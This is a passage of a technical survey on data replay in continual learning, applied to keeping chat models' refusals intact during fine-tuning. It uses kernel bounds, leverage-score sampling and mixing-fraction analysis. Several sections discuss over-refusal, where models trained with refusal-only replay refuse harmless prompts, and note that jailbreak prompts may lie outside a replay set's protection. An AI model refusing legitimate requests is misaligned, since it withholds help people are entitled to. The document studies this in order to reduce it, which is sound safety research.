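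*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) observes that theorists have mostly studied replay in linear regression, so the evidence that neural networks behave similarly comes from small experiments. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on their linear tasks, in 3 and in 50 dimensions. In both cases, forgetting rose with the first few replayed examples and fell as more were added, much as in the linear model.

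Mahdaviyeh and colleagues then tested replay on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one experiment, a network learned to separate two digits and then to separate two others. When it learned to separate 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned to separate 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. The researchers suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the network's boundary between them is sensitive to which few examples it sees again.

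In another experiment, the network learned all ten digits upright, then learned them rotated by 45° while replaying a single upright digit. Replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3 percentage points. Replaying a 5 made no clear difference on average over 80 runs, but it increased forgetting in many of them.

The experimenters gave the replayed examples as much total weight as the new examples in each batch, so a single stored digit could count as much as 32 new ones. In ordinary data mixing, it would make up about 3% of that batch. This weighting wouldn't affect the result in a linear model trained to convergence. But the MNIST networks were trained for only three passes over the data, so the heavy weight may well have exaggerated both the benefit and the harm.

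Mahdaviyeh and colleagues cite psychology studies of a similar effect in people, retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some items in a category makes a person more likely to forget the others.

### Replay after the new task

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, compare two ways of replaying old examples when a model learns a new task. One mixes the old examples into the new data. The other, sequential replay, trains the model on the new task first and then on the old examples alone. They ask whether sequential replay is the better choice when the old and new tasks are very different.

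Their linear setting is almost the same as that of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, with random inputs, separate true weights for each task and a warm start. The difference is that the replayed examples come from the old task but were not used when the model first trained on it. This changes the results a great deal, as the table shows for p = 1,000, n = 100, W = 1 and D = 2. The figure for sequential replay of examples the model has already learned is a calculation under the same assumptions, and the others follow from the published formulas.

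| Replay set | Forgetting if mixed in | Forgetting if replayed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 100 old examples already learned | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| 100 old examples new to the model | 0.045 | 0.009 |

Fresh examples help even when the tasks conflict, because each one gives the model new information about the old task. The gain is large here because the model has much left to learn. After its first 100 examples, its test error on the old task is still 0.9, compared with 1 for a model whose weights are all zero.

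Sequential replay can't increase forgetting in this setting. Training on old examples alone moves the model to the nearest weights that fit them. The old task's true weights w₁* also fit them, so by the projection argument this step can't move the model further from w₁*. Mixing doesn't guarantee this, because the model has to fit both tasks at once and w₁* doesn't fit the new one.

Deng and colleagues prove that mixing causes more forgetting than sequential replay exactly when

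(ξ₁D + ξ₂σ²)/W > 1,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are positive numbers that depend on p, n and the size of the replay set. In the example there is no noise and ξ₁ is about 2.5, so sequential replay is better once D exceeds 0.40. For the average test error over both tasks, the threshold is 0.53. If the tasks agree completely, mixing has a slight advantage, with forgetting of −0.180 against −0.171.

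They checked their formulas for longer sequences in a simulation with five tasks, 500 weights, 24 examples per task and 24 replayed examples. The averages over 1,000 runs matched the theory. Mixing worked better for similar tasks and sequential replay for dissimilar ones, and the advantage of sequential replay grew as the tasks became less similar.

Deng and colleagues tested a hybrid of mixed and sequential replay on image classifiers. Before each new task, they compared the direction in which it would push the network's weights with the direction for each old task. They then mixed examples from the old tasks into training on the new one, holding back at most one old task, the least similar, to replay afterwards. On five tasks made from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the hybrid raised final accuracy from 61.1% to 63.3% and cut forgetting from 13.3 to 9.6 percentage points.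 When the researchers distorted the images of one task to make it less like the rest, the hybrid cut forgetting from 15.2 points to 1.9.

These results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of training order. The hybrid gave the dissimilar task its own training stage, with up to 40 passes over the stored images and a much lower learning rate than the main stage. Some of the gain may come from those extra passes or the lower learning rate. The accuracy gains were also small, under 5 percentage points in every experiment.

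### Safety prompts beside ordinary task prompts

The jointly realisable setting is the better model of most downstream tasks. Ordinary chat models already refuse harmful requests and solve school mathematics problems, so a single set of weights can do both. The two kinds of prompt also come from different distributions, since a request for a bomb recipe looks nothing like a problem about apples. A model can therefore tell from the prompt which behaviour is appropriate, which the random-input models with a large D rule out.

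The conflicting case returns if the downstream data pair harmful requests with compliant answers, because the safety examples give different answers to the same kind of prompt. The warm-start formula suggests that replaying examples the model has already learned would protect little beyond those examples. Yet when Alssum and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, replay kept the attack success rate low on test prompts outside the replay set, so the protection spread much further than it does in the formula.

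Small angles between tasks are more likely when the downstream prompts resemble prompts the model should refuse. Training data for answering computer security questions, for instance, will include many prompts close to requests for malware. By analogy with Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' result, a handful of safety examples might do some harm there, and a larger set would be the safer choice. This is only an analogy, because their theorem shows that such pairs of tasks exist, not that they are common.

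The exchange of errors has a plausible counterpart in over-refusal. A developer who finds that a fine-tuned model has begun to comply with harmful requests might replay only refusals. Harmless prompts that look harmful are then in the position of x₁, because they belong to the old task, the model may have handled them correctly before, and the replay set has no examples to preserve their answers. In the same experiment, the model trained with replay refused far more harmless prompts than the one fine-tuned without it. That doesn't clearly show an exchange, because the model fine-tuned without replay also complied with most harmful prompts. Still, replaying both kinds of input fixed the problem in the linear example, and a safety replay set can likewise include harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers.

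A replay set drawn from the original safety data repeats examples the model has already learned, while a public substitute set is mostly new to it. In Deng and colleagues' formulas, new examples work better, but their model had learned only a tenth of what there was to know about the old task. A chat model that already refuses about 98% of harmful prompts has much less to gain from new examples, and a substitute set may also follow a slightly different rule about what to refuse.

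Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems can badly weaken refusal, which the random-input formulas fail to predict. With billions of weights and a few thousand examples, they predict almost no forgetting and almost no effect of replay, good or bad, because random inputs in so many dimensions hardly overlap. Real prompts must therefore overlap far more than random vectors of that size in the directions that affect the model's behaviour.

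## Kernel and neural network models: protection for prompts that were not replayed

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how strongly training on one prompt changes the model's output on another. Using a suitable kernel in place of the raw inputs extends the span condition for linear models to some neural networks. The condition can then also be partly met, so a developer can bound the damage to a prompt that is only similar to the replayed ones.

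### From inputs to gradients

Kernel regression turns each input x into a list of features φ(x), which may be very long. The model is linear in those features, with output f(x) = w·φ(x), and the kernel is the product k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Let f₁ be the model after the old task. If gradient descent then fits the new examples B, with targets y, exactly, the new model is

f₂(x) = f₁(x) + k(x, B) k(B, B)⁻¹ (y − f₁(B)).

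The term in brackets contains the old model's errors on the new examples, and the kernel terms convert those errors into a change in the output at x. With a single new example b, this change is the error at b times k(x, b)/k(b, b). If x has a kernel value of zero with every new example, its output stays the same.

A neural network is not linear in its weights θ, but it is nearly so for small changes:

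f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives how much the output at x changes per unit change in each weight. The right-hand side is a linear model with the gradients as its features, and its kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. They showed that this kernel stays constant during training if the network's layers are infinitely wide. Each weight then needs to move only slightly, so the gradients hardly change. Evron and colleagues point out that any result about linear regression then applies to the network too.

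These formulas describe one number per prompt, while a chat model produces a probability for every token. One reasonable choice for f(x) is the log-odds of refusal, which is positive if the answer is more likely than not to open with a refusal. The starting weights θ₀ are then those of the safety-trained model. Measurements are needed to determine whether real fine-tuning moves the weights little enough for the approximation to hold.

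### How far protection spreads from a replayed prompt

Let R be the replay set and u the change in the weights. Suppose that training on the mixture leaves the model's outputs on R where they were. Then u is perpendicular to the features of every replayed prompt, and only the part of φ(x) outside their span can affect the change at x. The squared length of that part is

k(x, x|R) = k(x, x) − k(x, R) k(R, R)⁻¹ k(R, x).

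By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the linear case,

|f₂(x) − f₁(x)| ≤ √k(x, x|R) · ‖u‖.

This is a standard result about interpolation, the problem of estimating a function from its values at a few points. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives two proofs and notes that √k(x, x|R) is known as the power function. When the result is applied to replay, the function to estimate is the change f₂ − f₁, which is zero at every replayed prompt. The kernel estimate from those values is zero everywhere, so its error at x is the whole change at x.

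The bound can't be improved without further information. For any prompt x outside the span of the replay set, some update of length ‖u‖ leaves all the replayed outputs unchanged and changes the output at x by as much as the bound allows.

If k(x, x) = 1 for each of two safety prompts, the power function at both is 1 without replay. When their kernel similarity is 0.9, replaying one prompt reduces the power function at the other to √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The protection weakens quickly as the similarity drops, with the power function at the other prompt rising from about 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99 to 0.87 at 0.5.

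Whether these factors are small enough to protect a refusal depends on how firmly the model refuses at the start. Suppose the update has length 10 and the log-odds of refusal at the second prompt start at 5. Without replay, the log-odds could fall by as much as 10, so the model might stop refusing. If the developer replays a prompt with similarity 0.9, the change is at most 4.4 and the log-odds stay positive. With similarity 0.8, the limit is 6, which is more than 5, so refusal is no longer guaranteed. This comparison keeps the update's length fixed, but replay can lengthen the update, as in the linear model, so the real benefit may be smaller.

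Replaying more prompts helps less than one might expect if they all resemble the test prompt equally. This table, calculated from the formula, assumes that every pair of prompts is equally similar, including pairs within the replay set.

| Similarity of every pair | 1 prompt replayed | 10 prompts replayed | 100 prompts replayed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
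| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a similarity of 0.9, the prompts share a part with a squared length of 0.9, and each has its own part with a squared length of 0.1. Replay soon protects the shared part, but replaying other prompts cannot protect the test prompt's own part, however many are used. Getting below 0.32 requires replayed prompts that are more similar to the test prompt.

The bound limits change from the model's earlier behaviour, whether that was refusing or helping. It must be modified if the replayed answers differ from the model's own, as they may with a public substitute dataset. Let δ be the list of changes in the outputs on R. The change at x is then k(x, R) k(R, R)⁻¹ δ, plus or minus at most √k(x, x|R) · ‖u‖. With one replayed prompt at similarity 0.9, the first term is 0.9δ. If training raises the log-odds of refusal by 5 at a replayed harmful prompt, it tends to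 raise them by 4.5 at a harmless prompt with that similarity. This is one way that replaying only refusals could cause over-refusal in a kernel model.

### How many prompts cover the old task

In the linear model, r independent examples protect an old task of rank r completely. The features of real prompts are unlikely to have a low rank in this strict sense, because each prompt probably differs from the others at least slightly. A developer who accepts a small change in the outputs can ignore directions in which the prompts barely vary. Suppose the old task has n prompts, and let K be the n × n table of their kernel values, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Each eigenvalue measures how much the prompts' features vary along one direction. The effective dimension at tolerance λ is

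d_eff(λ) = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ).

A direction with an eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes the effective dimension as a continuous stand-in for the rank, and the two are equal at λ = 0.

The effective dimension depends mainly on how fast the eigenvalues shrink. The table gives calculated values for prompts with k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, which corresponds to a power function of 0.1.

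| Eigenvalues | Effective dimension, 10,000 old prompts | Effective dimension, 1,000,000 old prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each half the one before | 19 | 26 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | about 1,200 | about 12,000 |
| All equal | about 9,900 | about 990,000 |

If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the old task can grow a hundredfold with little effect on how many prompts the developer has to replay. The developer has to replay nearly all of them when the eigenvalues are equal, because the prompts then have nothing in common.

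To build a replay set using the effective dimension, we need a way to choose prompts. In *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method*, Musco and Musco (2016) studied how to approximate a large kernel table from a few of its columns. They sample point i with a probability based on its ridge leverage score, the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to the effective dimension. A point has a high score when the other points can't reproduce it well.

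Their theorem holds for any kernel and any λ > 0. The number of sampled points is on the order of d_eff · log(d_eff/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability and is below 1/8. With probability at least 1 − δ, K exceeds its approximation by at most λI. The diagonal entries of that difference are the values k(x, x|R) for the old prompts, where R is the set of sampled points. The power function is therefore at most √λ at every old prompt, including those the developer didn't replay.

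The constant behind "of the order of" is large. Musco and Musco's algorithm multiplies each score by 16 · log(d_eff/δ). With δ = 0.1, it selects about 1,600 prompts on average from the 10,000 with an effective dimension of 19, and the theorem allows for twice as many. For the million prompts, the average is about 2,300. Musco and Musco also note that no approximation of this accuracy can have a rank much below the effective dimension. A well-chosen replay set therefore needs somewhere between about 20 prompts and a few thousand, and the number may well be near the lower end.

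*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) reports a related guarantee for the average. Sampling about r log r points by leverage score gives a total error comparable to that of the best rank-r approximation. That error is the sum of k(x, x|R) over the old prompts, so the guarantee limits the typical change but still allows large changes on a few prompts. The limit on every prompt is more useful for safety, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

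Simple random sampling has no such guarantee. Musco and Musco describe data with one large cluster and several small ones, where a uniform sample takes too many points from the large cluster and may miss a small one. In safety data, a small cluster might be the 1% of prompts about a rare kind of harm. A uniform sample of 100 prompts has about a 37% chance of missing that 1% entirely. *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about prediction error in kernel regression. Leverage-based sampling needs a number of points proportional to the effective dimension, and uniform sampling needs more.

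*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* advises against leverage scores for general-purpose approximation. *Greedy regularized kernel interpolation* (2018) discusses an alternative, choosing points one at a time by the power function. For replay, the developer would repeatedly add the old prompt where the power function is highest, which is the prompt with the weakest protection so far. This requires only kernel values, so the developer can do it before knowing the downstream task.

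The guarantee from leverage scores covers only the prompts in the old set. For other prompts, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives a bound based on the largest gap between replayed points near x, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. For one common such kernel (the Matérn kernel of order 1), with evenly spaced points in p dimensions, the power function shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/p), where n is now the number of replayed points. Halving it takes four times as many points in two dimensions, but about a million times as many in 20. A modest replay set can therefore cover unseen prompts only if they vary in few directions. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, may be unlike anything in the replay set. The power function there could be close to 1, in which case the bound would offer only about as much protection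 as it does without replay.

### Kernel theories of forgetting

Three studies apply the neural tangent kernel to networks that learn tasks in sequence. Two of them examine a method that is equivalent to replay under the kernel assumptions, but none analyses replay itself.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, show that training on a series of tasks is a series of kernel regressions. Each one fits only the errors that the previous model makes on the new task. They also give a formula for the length of the update. Without regularisation, it reduces to

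‖u‖² = eᵀ k(B, B)⁻¹ e,

where e is the list of those errors. A model that already solves the new task has e = 0 and doesn't move.

Bennani and colleagues analyse orthogonal gradient descent, which stores the gradients of the model's outputs on old examples. During training on a new task, the method removes from each step any component along the stored gradients. They prove that the outputs on the stored examples then don't change, however many tasks follow, so a model whose memory holds every old training example forgets none of them.

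In a kernel model, replay reaches the same weights as orthogonal gradient descent. Both methods end at the shortest update that fits the new task and is perpendicular to the stored features. This assumes squared error, a constant kernel, training to convergence without regularisation, and a model that already fits the replayed examples. Under these conditions, results about orthogonal gradient descent also apply to replay. Replaying the examples R effectively changes the kernel for the new task from k(x, x′) to k(x, x′|R). Substituting this kernel into the regression formula gives the exact change in the model's output at any prompt, instead of a bound.

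Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, work out how much a network forgets when the memory is limited. They define forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the outputs on the old task's test inputs. The overlap matrix compares the directions that the old task's features span with those of the new task. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. For one new task and no protection, they prove

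forgetting ≤ σ₁² · cos²θ₁ · ‖u‖²,

where θ₁ is the smallest principal angle and σ₁ measures how widely the old features spread along their main direction.

They then propose storing the q main directions of the old features instead of the gradients of randomly chosen examples. This replaces σ₁ in the bound with σ_{q+1}, the spread along the most important direction that the memory leaves out. If the spreads shrink fast, the effective dimension is small and a small memory is enough. If the spreads are all equal, storing main directions has no advantage. A replay set can contain only actual examples, not arbitrary directions, but Musco and Musco's theorem shows that well-chosen examples come close.

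Doan and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers. When the tasks were the same handwritten digits at different rotations, 100 main directions worked about as well as the gradients of 200 random examples. When each task shuffled the pixels differently, which left little structure to exploit, the advantage nearly disappeared. Forgetting was 9.1 percentage points with the main directions and 9.7 with the random examples.

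Doan and colleagues also compared both versions with A-GEM, a method that keeps old examples and recomputes their gradients as the weights change. A-GEM had the least forgetting on the rotated digits (9.9 points, against 11.7 for stored main directions) but far more on a sequence of tasks from the CIFAR-100 photographs (31.4 points against 5.4). They found that the kernel stopped changing after the first photograph task but kept changing on the digits, where the stored gradients went out of date. Bennani and colleagues also found that changes in the kernel weaken orthogonal gradient descent. Replay has an advantage when the kernel changes, because each replayed example produces a fresh gradient at the current weights.

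Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate a very wide network's average error on fresh inputs rather than its worst-case error. Both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, and their correct answers have correlation ρ. With plenty of data for both tasks, the network ends up giving the new task's answers everywhere. According to their formula, its error on the old task, which was close to zero before the new task, approaches 2(1 − ρ) times the error of a model that always outputs zero. At ρ = 0.95, this is 10% of that model's error. At ρ = 0.5, the network does no better on the old task than that model.

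A network can forget even if both tasks have the same correct answers. Karakida and Akaho prove that this happens when the old task has far more examples than the new one, while with equal numbers and no noise the error falls. In the formula of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, further training on the same true weights always helped, but their inputs varied equally in all directions. When a kernel has unequal eigenvalues, the errors that remain after a large old task lie mostly in directions where inputs vary little. Fitting a few new examples exactly can correct those errors by introducing new ones in directions where inputs vary a lot. Karakida and Akaho saw similar patterns in ordinary image classifiers.

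Karakida and Akaho leave replay to future work. They also say that extending their analysis to changing input distributions is essential for some applications. Safety is one such application, because harmful requests and ordinary task prompts come from different distributions.

### When a network learns new features

If the kernel is fixed, a developer could work out before fine-tuning which prompts a replay set protects. When a network changes its features during training, it also changes which prompts resemble each other. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji study a small network of this type, which can forget even though it replays every old training example while learning each new task.

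Each input in their model has two parts. One contains the task's signal, a fixed direction whose sign depends on the class. The other is random noise, perpendicular to all the signals. The network has one layer of h hidden neurons and cubes each neuron's response. Because the slope of z³ is 3z², a neuron that barely responds to a pattern learns it very slowly. So whichever part the network learns faster at first, the signal or the noise, can dominate training.

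If noise dominates learning, the network separates its training examples by their individual noise, which doesn't help it classify fresh inputs. Replay then repeats the old examples with the same noise. Forgetting here means that the network classifies fresh inputs from the old task almost perfectly after learning it, but later does hardly better than chance.

For an early task j and a later task m, the conditions depend on the accumulated signal

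S_m = Σ_{p≤m} α_p³ A_{p,j} / (σ√d)³.

Here α_p is the strength of task p's signal, A_{p,j} is its correlation with the signal of task j, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the number of dimensions. Each task has n examples, and σ₀ is the size of the random starting weights. The symbols ≳ and ≲ mean ≥ and ≤ up to constant factors.

| Outcome for task j | Condition |
|---|---|
| The network learns it | S_j ≳ (1 + nj²/√d)/(jn) |
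| It then forgets it by task m | m²/(h^(2/3) σ₀² σ² d^(13/6)) ≲ S_m ≲ α_j h^(1/3)/n |
| It still knows it after task m | S_m ≳ α_j h^(1/3) σ₀ ((1 − (j−1)/m) + nm/√d)/n |

The theorem also assumes noise of order d^(−0.51), very small random starting weights, and numbers of examples and neurons that grow no faster than a power of log d. The conditions for forgetting and for retention overlap, because the lower limit for retention contains the tiny factor σ₀. The theorem guarantees only that each outcome occurs at some point in training. It is therefore evidence that full replay can fail, but it doesn't give a threshold that a developer could use.

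Ding and colleagues also produced the failure in a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and three tasks. With weak signals, 100 examples per task and a correlation of 0.01 between the tasks' signals, the network learned the first task and then forgot it, despite full replay. Raising the correlation to 0.3 or 0.7 reduced the forgetting, because the later tasks reinforced the first task's signal. When the signals were moderately or strongly correlated, training first on the task with the strongest signal helped the network learn the tasks with weaker signals.

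Refusal and school mathematics probably share little signal, similar to the case where the simulated network forgot. But that network started from random weights and had to find each signal in a small set of noisy examples. A chat model begins fine-tuning with features that already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has learned the signal much more strongly than the noise. The result is still a reason not to judge replay by its training loss, because a model can fit every replayed refusal and fail on new harmful prompts if it has memorised accidental details of the replayed ones.

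### Bounds from information theory

Information-theoretic bounds avoid assumptions about kernels or features altogether. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bound the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training mixture. With b replayed examples, n new ones, and a constant s that limits how widely the loss varies, they obtain

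|gap| ≤ √( 2s² I / (b + n) ),

averaged over random choices of the replay set. The quantity I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training mixture, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the particular examples used.

Adding replayed examples increases b + n, but it can also increase the mutual information I. Wen and colleagues prove that I grows at least in proportion, so the bound is smallest with a single replayed example. They take this as support for replaying a few examples rather than all the old data, but the support is weak because a model can have a small gap and still have a high loss. For example, a model that ignores its training data has zero mutual information and no gap, but it may be useless at both tasks.

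Wen and colleagues also treat the training loss on the mixture as an unbiased estimate of the loss over all the tasks' data, which is true only if the old tasks have the same weight in the mixture as in the full data. Suppose the mixture has one replayed example and 1,000 new ones, and a fixed model solves the new task but always fails the old one. Its training loss is about 0.001 and its mutual information is zero, but its average loss over the two tasks is 0.5. The bound can therefore hold only for a test loss that weights the tasks as the mixture does, and the old task barely affects that loss when the replay set is small.

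Deterministic training can also make the mutual information infinite, in which case the bound places no limit on the gap. Wen and colleagues derive other versions that stay finite, some of which depend only on the model's losses, and report that these track the true gap closely in experiments on real datasets. A developer could use them to judge whether a model has overfitted its training mixture, but none of these bounds limits forgetting.

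## What the mixing fraction changes in the training objective

In linear and kernel models, protection depends on which examples are in the replay set, and their share of the training data stops mattering once training has converged. The share does matter in real fine-tuning, which stops much earlier, and for pairs of tasks that have no joint solution.

Let f be the share of the safety examples in the loss:

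L_f(θ) = (1 − f) · L_task(θ) + f · L_safety(θ)

L_task and L_safety are each averages over their own examples, so f equals the mixing fraction if every example has the same weight in the loss.

### Tasks that one model can satisfy

Peng and colleagues proved that if some weights minimise both the safety loss and the downstream loss, L_f has the same minimisers for every f strictly between 0 and 1. At f = 0 the safety term disappears, so every solution of the downstream task minimises L_f, whether or not it is safe. Adding 1% replay therefore changes which weights are optimal, while increasing it from 1% to 10% only changes how fast training reaches them.

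A small mixing fraction f can greatly slow learning from the safety examples. Along a direction in the weights that only those examples constrain, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηfb, where b is the curvature of the safety loss in that direction. The error shrinks about 33 times more slowly at f = 0.03 than at f = 1. If ηb = 0.01, halving it takes 69 steps at f = 1 and about 2,300 at f = 0.03. Three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 16 take about 940 steps, which would remove a quarter of the error at f = 0.03.

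A safety-trained model starts with almost no safety error, so replay has to limit and repair the damage the new task causes. A model with two weights illustrates this. The safety example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the task example has input (0.71, 0.71) and target 1.41. The weights (1, 1) fit both. Training starts from (1, 0), which fits only the safety example, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

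| Safety share f | Largest safety error during training | Safety error after 500 steps | Steps until it falls below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.39 | about 4,600 |
| 3% | 0.46 | 0.24 | about 1,600 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.05 | about 490 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.00 | about 130 |

At a mixing fraction of 3%, replay hardly reduces the initial damage to safety. The model first loses safety behaviour as it fits the task and then slowly recovers it, so the result depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

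Replay is slow to act because its pull grows with the damage. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, work out how replay affects the old loss in a single step. For plain gradient descent with a small enough step, the safety loss falls if

f · ‖g_safety‖² + (1 − f) · g_safety·g_task > 0,

where g_safety and g_task are the gradients of the two losses. At the safety optimum g_safety is zero, so replay has no effect at first. Suppose the task gradient then points slightly against safety, with a cosine of −0.1 between the two. At f = 0.03, replay gains the upper hand once the safety gradient is about 3.2 times as long as the task gradient. Ma and colleagues warn that more replay isn't always better, because a larger safety term also lengthens the step, which can overshoot, and competes with the new task.

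One study varied when a model saw its replayed examples, keeping the examples, their order and their number the same. Late replay could lead to similar final accuracy, but the loss on the old task rose above its starting level during training. A developer who tests only the finished model would miss this rise.

Language models train on log loss, which has no finite optimum if the model can fit every example, because the model can always lower the loss by becoming more confident. In the simplest case, a single refusal that nothing else affects, the log-odds of refusing after t steps grow roughly as log(f·t), where f is the mixing fraction. At f = 0.03, they are about 3.5 lower than at f = 1. That gap stays constant as the log-odds grow, so it matters less as training continues.

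Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the same fading in ordinary networks. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but this effect disappeared after enough passes over the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why this happens.

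The effect of the loss weights faded slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme loss weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A penalty on large model weights also preserved some of the effect. So at the usual length of fine-tuning, f still matters even for tasks that one model can satisfy.

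Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, and giving the remaining examples more weight didn't undo it. For replay, this suggests that a developer can't make up for a small safety set by scaling up its loss.

### Tasks that conflict

If no weights minimise both losses, f determines the compromise. Consider a single weight, with a task loss of curvature a around one optimum and a safety loss of curvature b around another. Setting the derivative of L_f to zero shows how far the solution moves from the safety optimum towards the task optimum, as a share of the distance between them:

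(1 − f)a / ((1 − f)a + fb)

| Safety share f | b = a | b = 10a | b = 100a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 3% | 97% | 76% | 24% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

If the fine-tuning and safety losses have equal curvature, 3% replay has almost no effect. If the safety loss has 100 times the curvature, the same 3% limits the model to 24% of the distance it would move without replay. The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, so it rises by only 6% as much. The right replay fraction therefore depends on the pair of tasks.

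The replay loss may also not be quadratic. Bach and colleagues describe a safety basin with a sharp edge. If the replay loss has a similar shape, its gradient would be small inside the basin and large at the edge, so even a small share of replay data might stop the weights there.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind for safety training and notes that a larger weight on refusals may make the model less useful. But replay doesn't always reduce performance on the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing general web text into the last stage of training lowered the loss on the new task as well. Adding the best share of web text had the same effect as using 1.87 times as much task data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. These experiments replayed general text rather than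 refusals, so they show only that training on an old task need not hurt a new one.

### A model that keeps exactly the replayed share

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a result that seems to leave little hope for small fractions. In their model, outputs form two clusters, or modes. The old behaviour produces outputs from a distribution p_old and the new task from p_new, both normal distributions with the same spread. The learner's own output distribution is

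q = β · p_old + (1 − β) · p_new,

where β is the old mass, the probability of an output from the old mode. The learner can forget in two ways. In mass forgetting, β falls to zero. In drift, the learner still produces old-mode outputs, but their centre moves away from the correct place.

Supervised training on new data alone causes mass forgetting, even if the learner already has both modes exactly right. The loss increases with β, so its only minimum is at β = 0. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of β is

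β − (average probability that a new example came from the old mode).

If the modes are far apart, the second term is close to zero, and training keeps lowering β. The collapse slows as it proceeds. With a learning rate of 0.1 and negligible overlap, β falls from 50% to 10% in about 100 steps, but takes about 920 more steps to reach 1%.

If a share f of the training data comes from the old mode, the best value of β is exactly f, because the data are a mixture with old mass f and the learner can match them perfectly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider leaving the data unchanged and mixing old outputs into the model's distribution. In that case, the part the learner controls still collapses, and the only old mass left is what the developer added by hand.

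In Kleiman and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on mathematics and then law kept nearly all of its accuracy in mathematics, although old data made up only about a ninth of the supervised tokens. By contrast, if the theorem applied directly to a chat model, 3% replay would leave a model that refuses harmful requests 3% of the time.

The likely explanation is that the two-mode learner has no prompt to tell it which behaviour is wanted. It can only learn how often each one occurs. A chat model learns a separate answer distribution for each prompt. The following argument goes beyond what Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove. Suppose the safety examples all contain refusals and the task examples all contain helpful answers. Let d_safety(x) and d_task(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in the two datasets. A flexible model with enough data would then refuse x with probability

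f · d_safety(x) / ( f · d_safety(x) + (1 − f) · d_task(x) ).

If x is equally likely in both datasets, the probability of refusal is f, as in the theorem. At f = 0.03, a prompt that is 32 times as likely in the safety data is refused about half the time, and one that is 1,000 times as likely is refused 97% of the time. A request for a bomb recipe practically never occurs in a set of school mathematics problems, so almost any positive share of safety data is enough in the long run. The share matters most for prompts that could belong to either dataset, such as questions about computer security, where a larger f also means more refusals of legitimate questions.

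Without replay (f = 0), the training objective includes no harmful prompts, so it doesn't reward the model for complying with them. Any loss of refusal must come from changes to weights that the model uses for both harmful prompts and fine-tuning prompts. The formula doesn't include this overlap.

### Reinforcement learning and batches without old examples

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments:

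KL(p ‖ q) = E_{y∼p} [ log p(y) − log q(y) ]

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, KL(data ‖ model), which averages over the answers in the data. Reinforcement learning has the model write answers, scores them with a reward r, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It usually also penalises distance from a reference model π_ref, so the model π maximises

E_π[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

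where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ), and any other model falls short of it by exactly τ · KL(π ‖ π*). Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore minimises the reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ target). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the key difference is which distribution supplies the samples.

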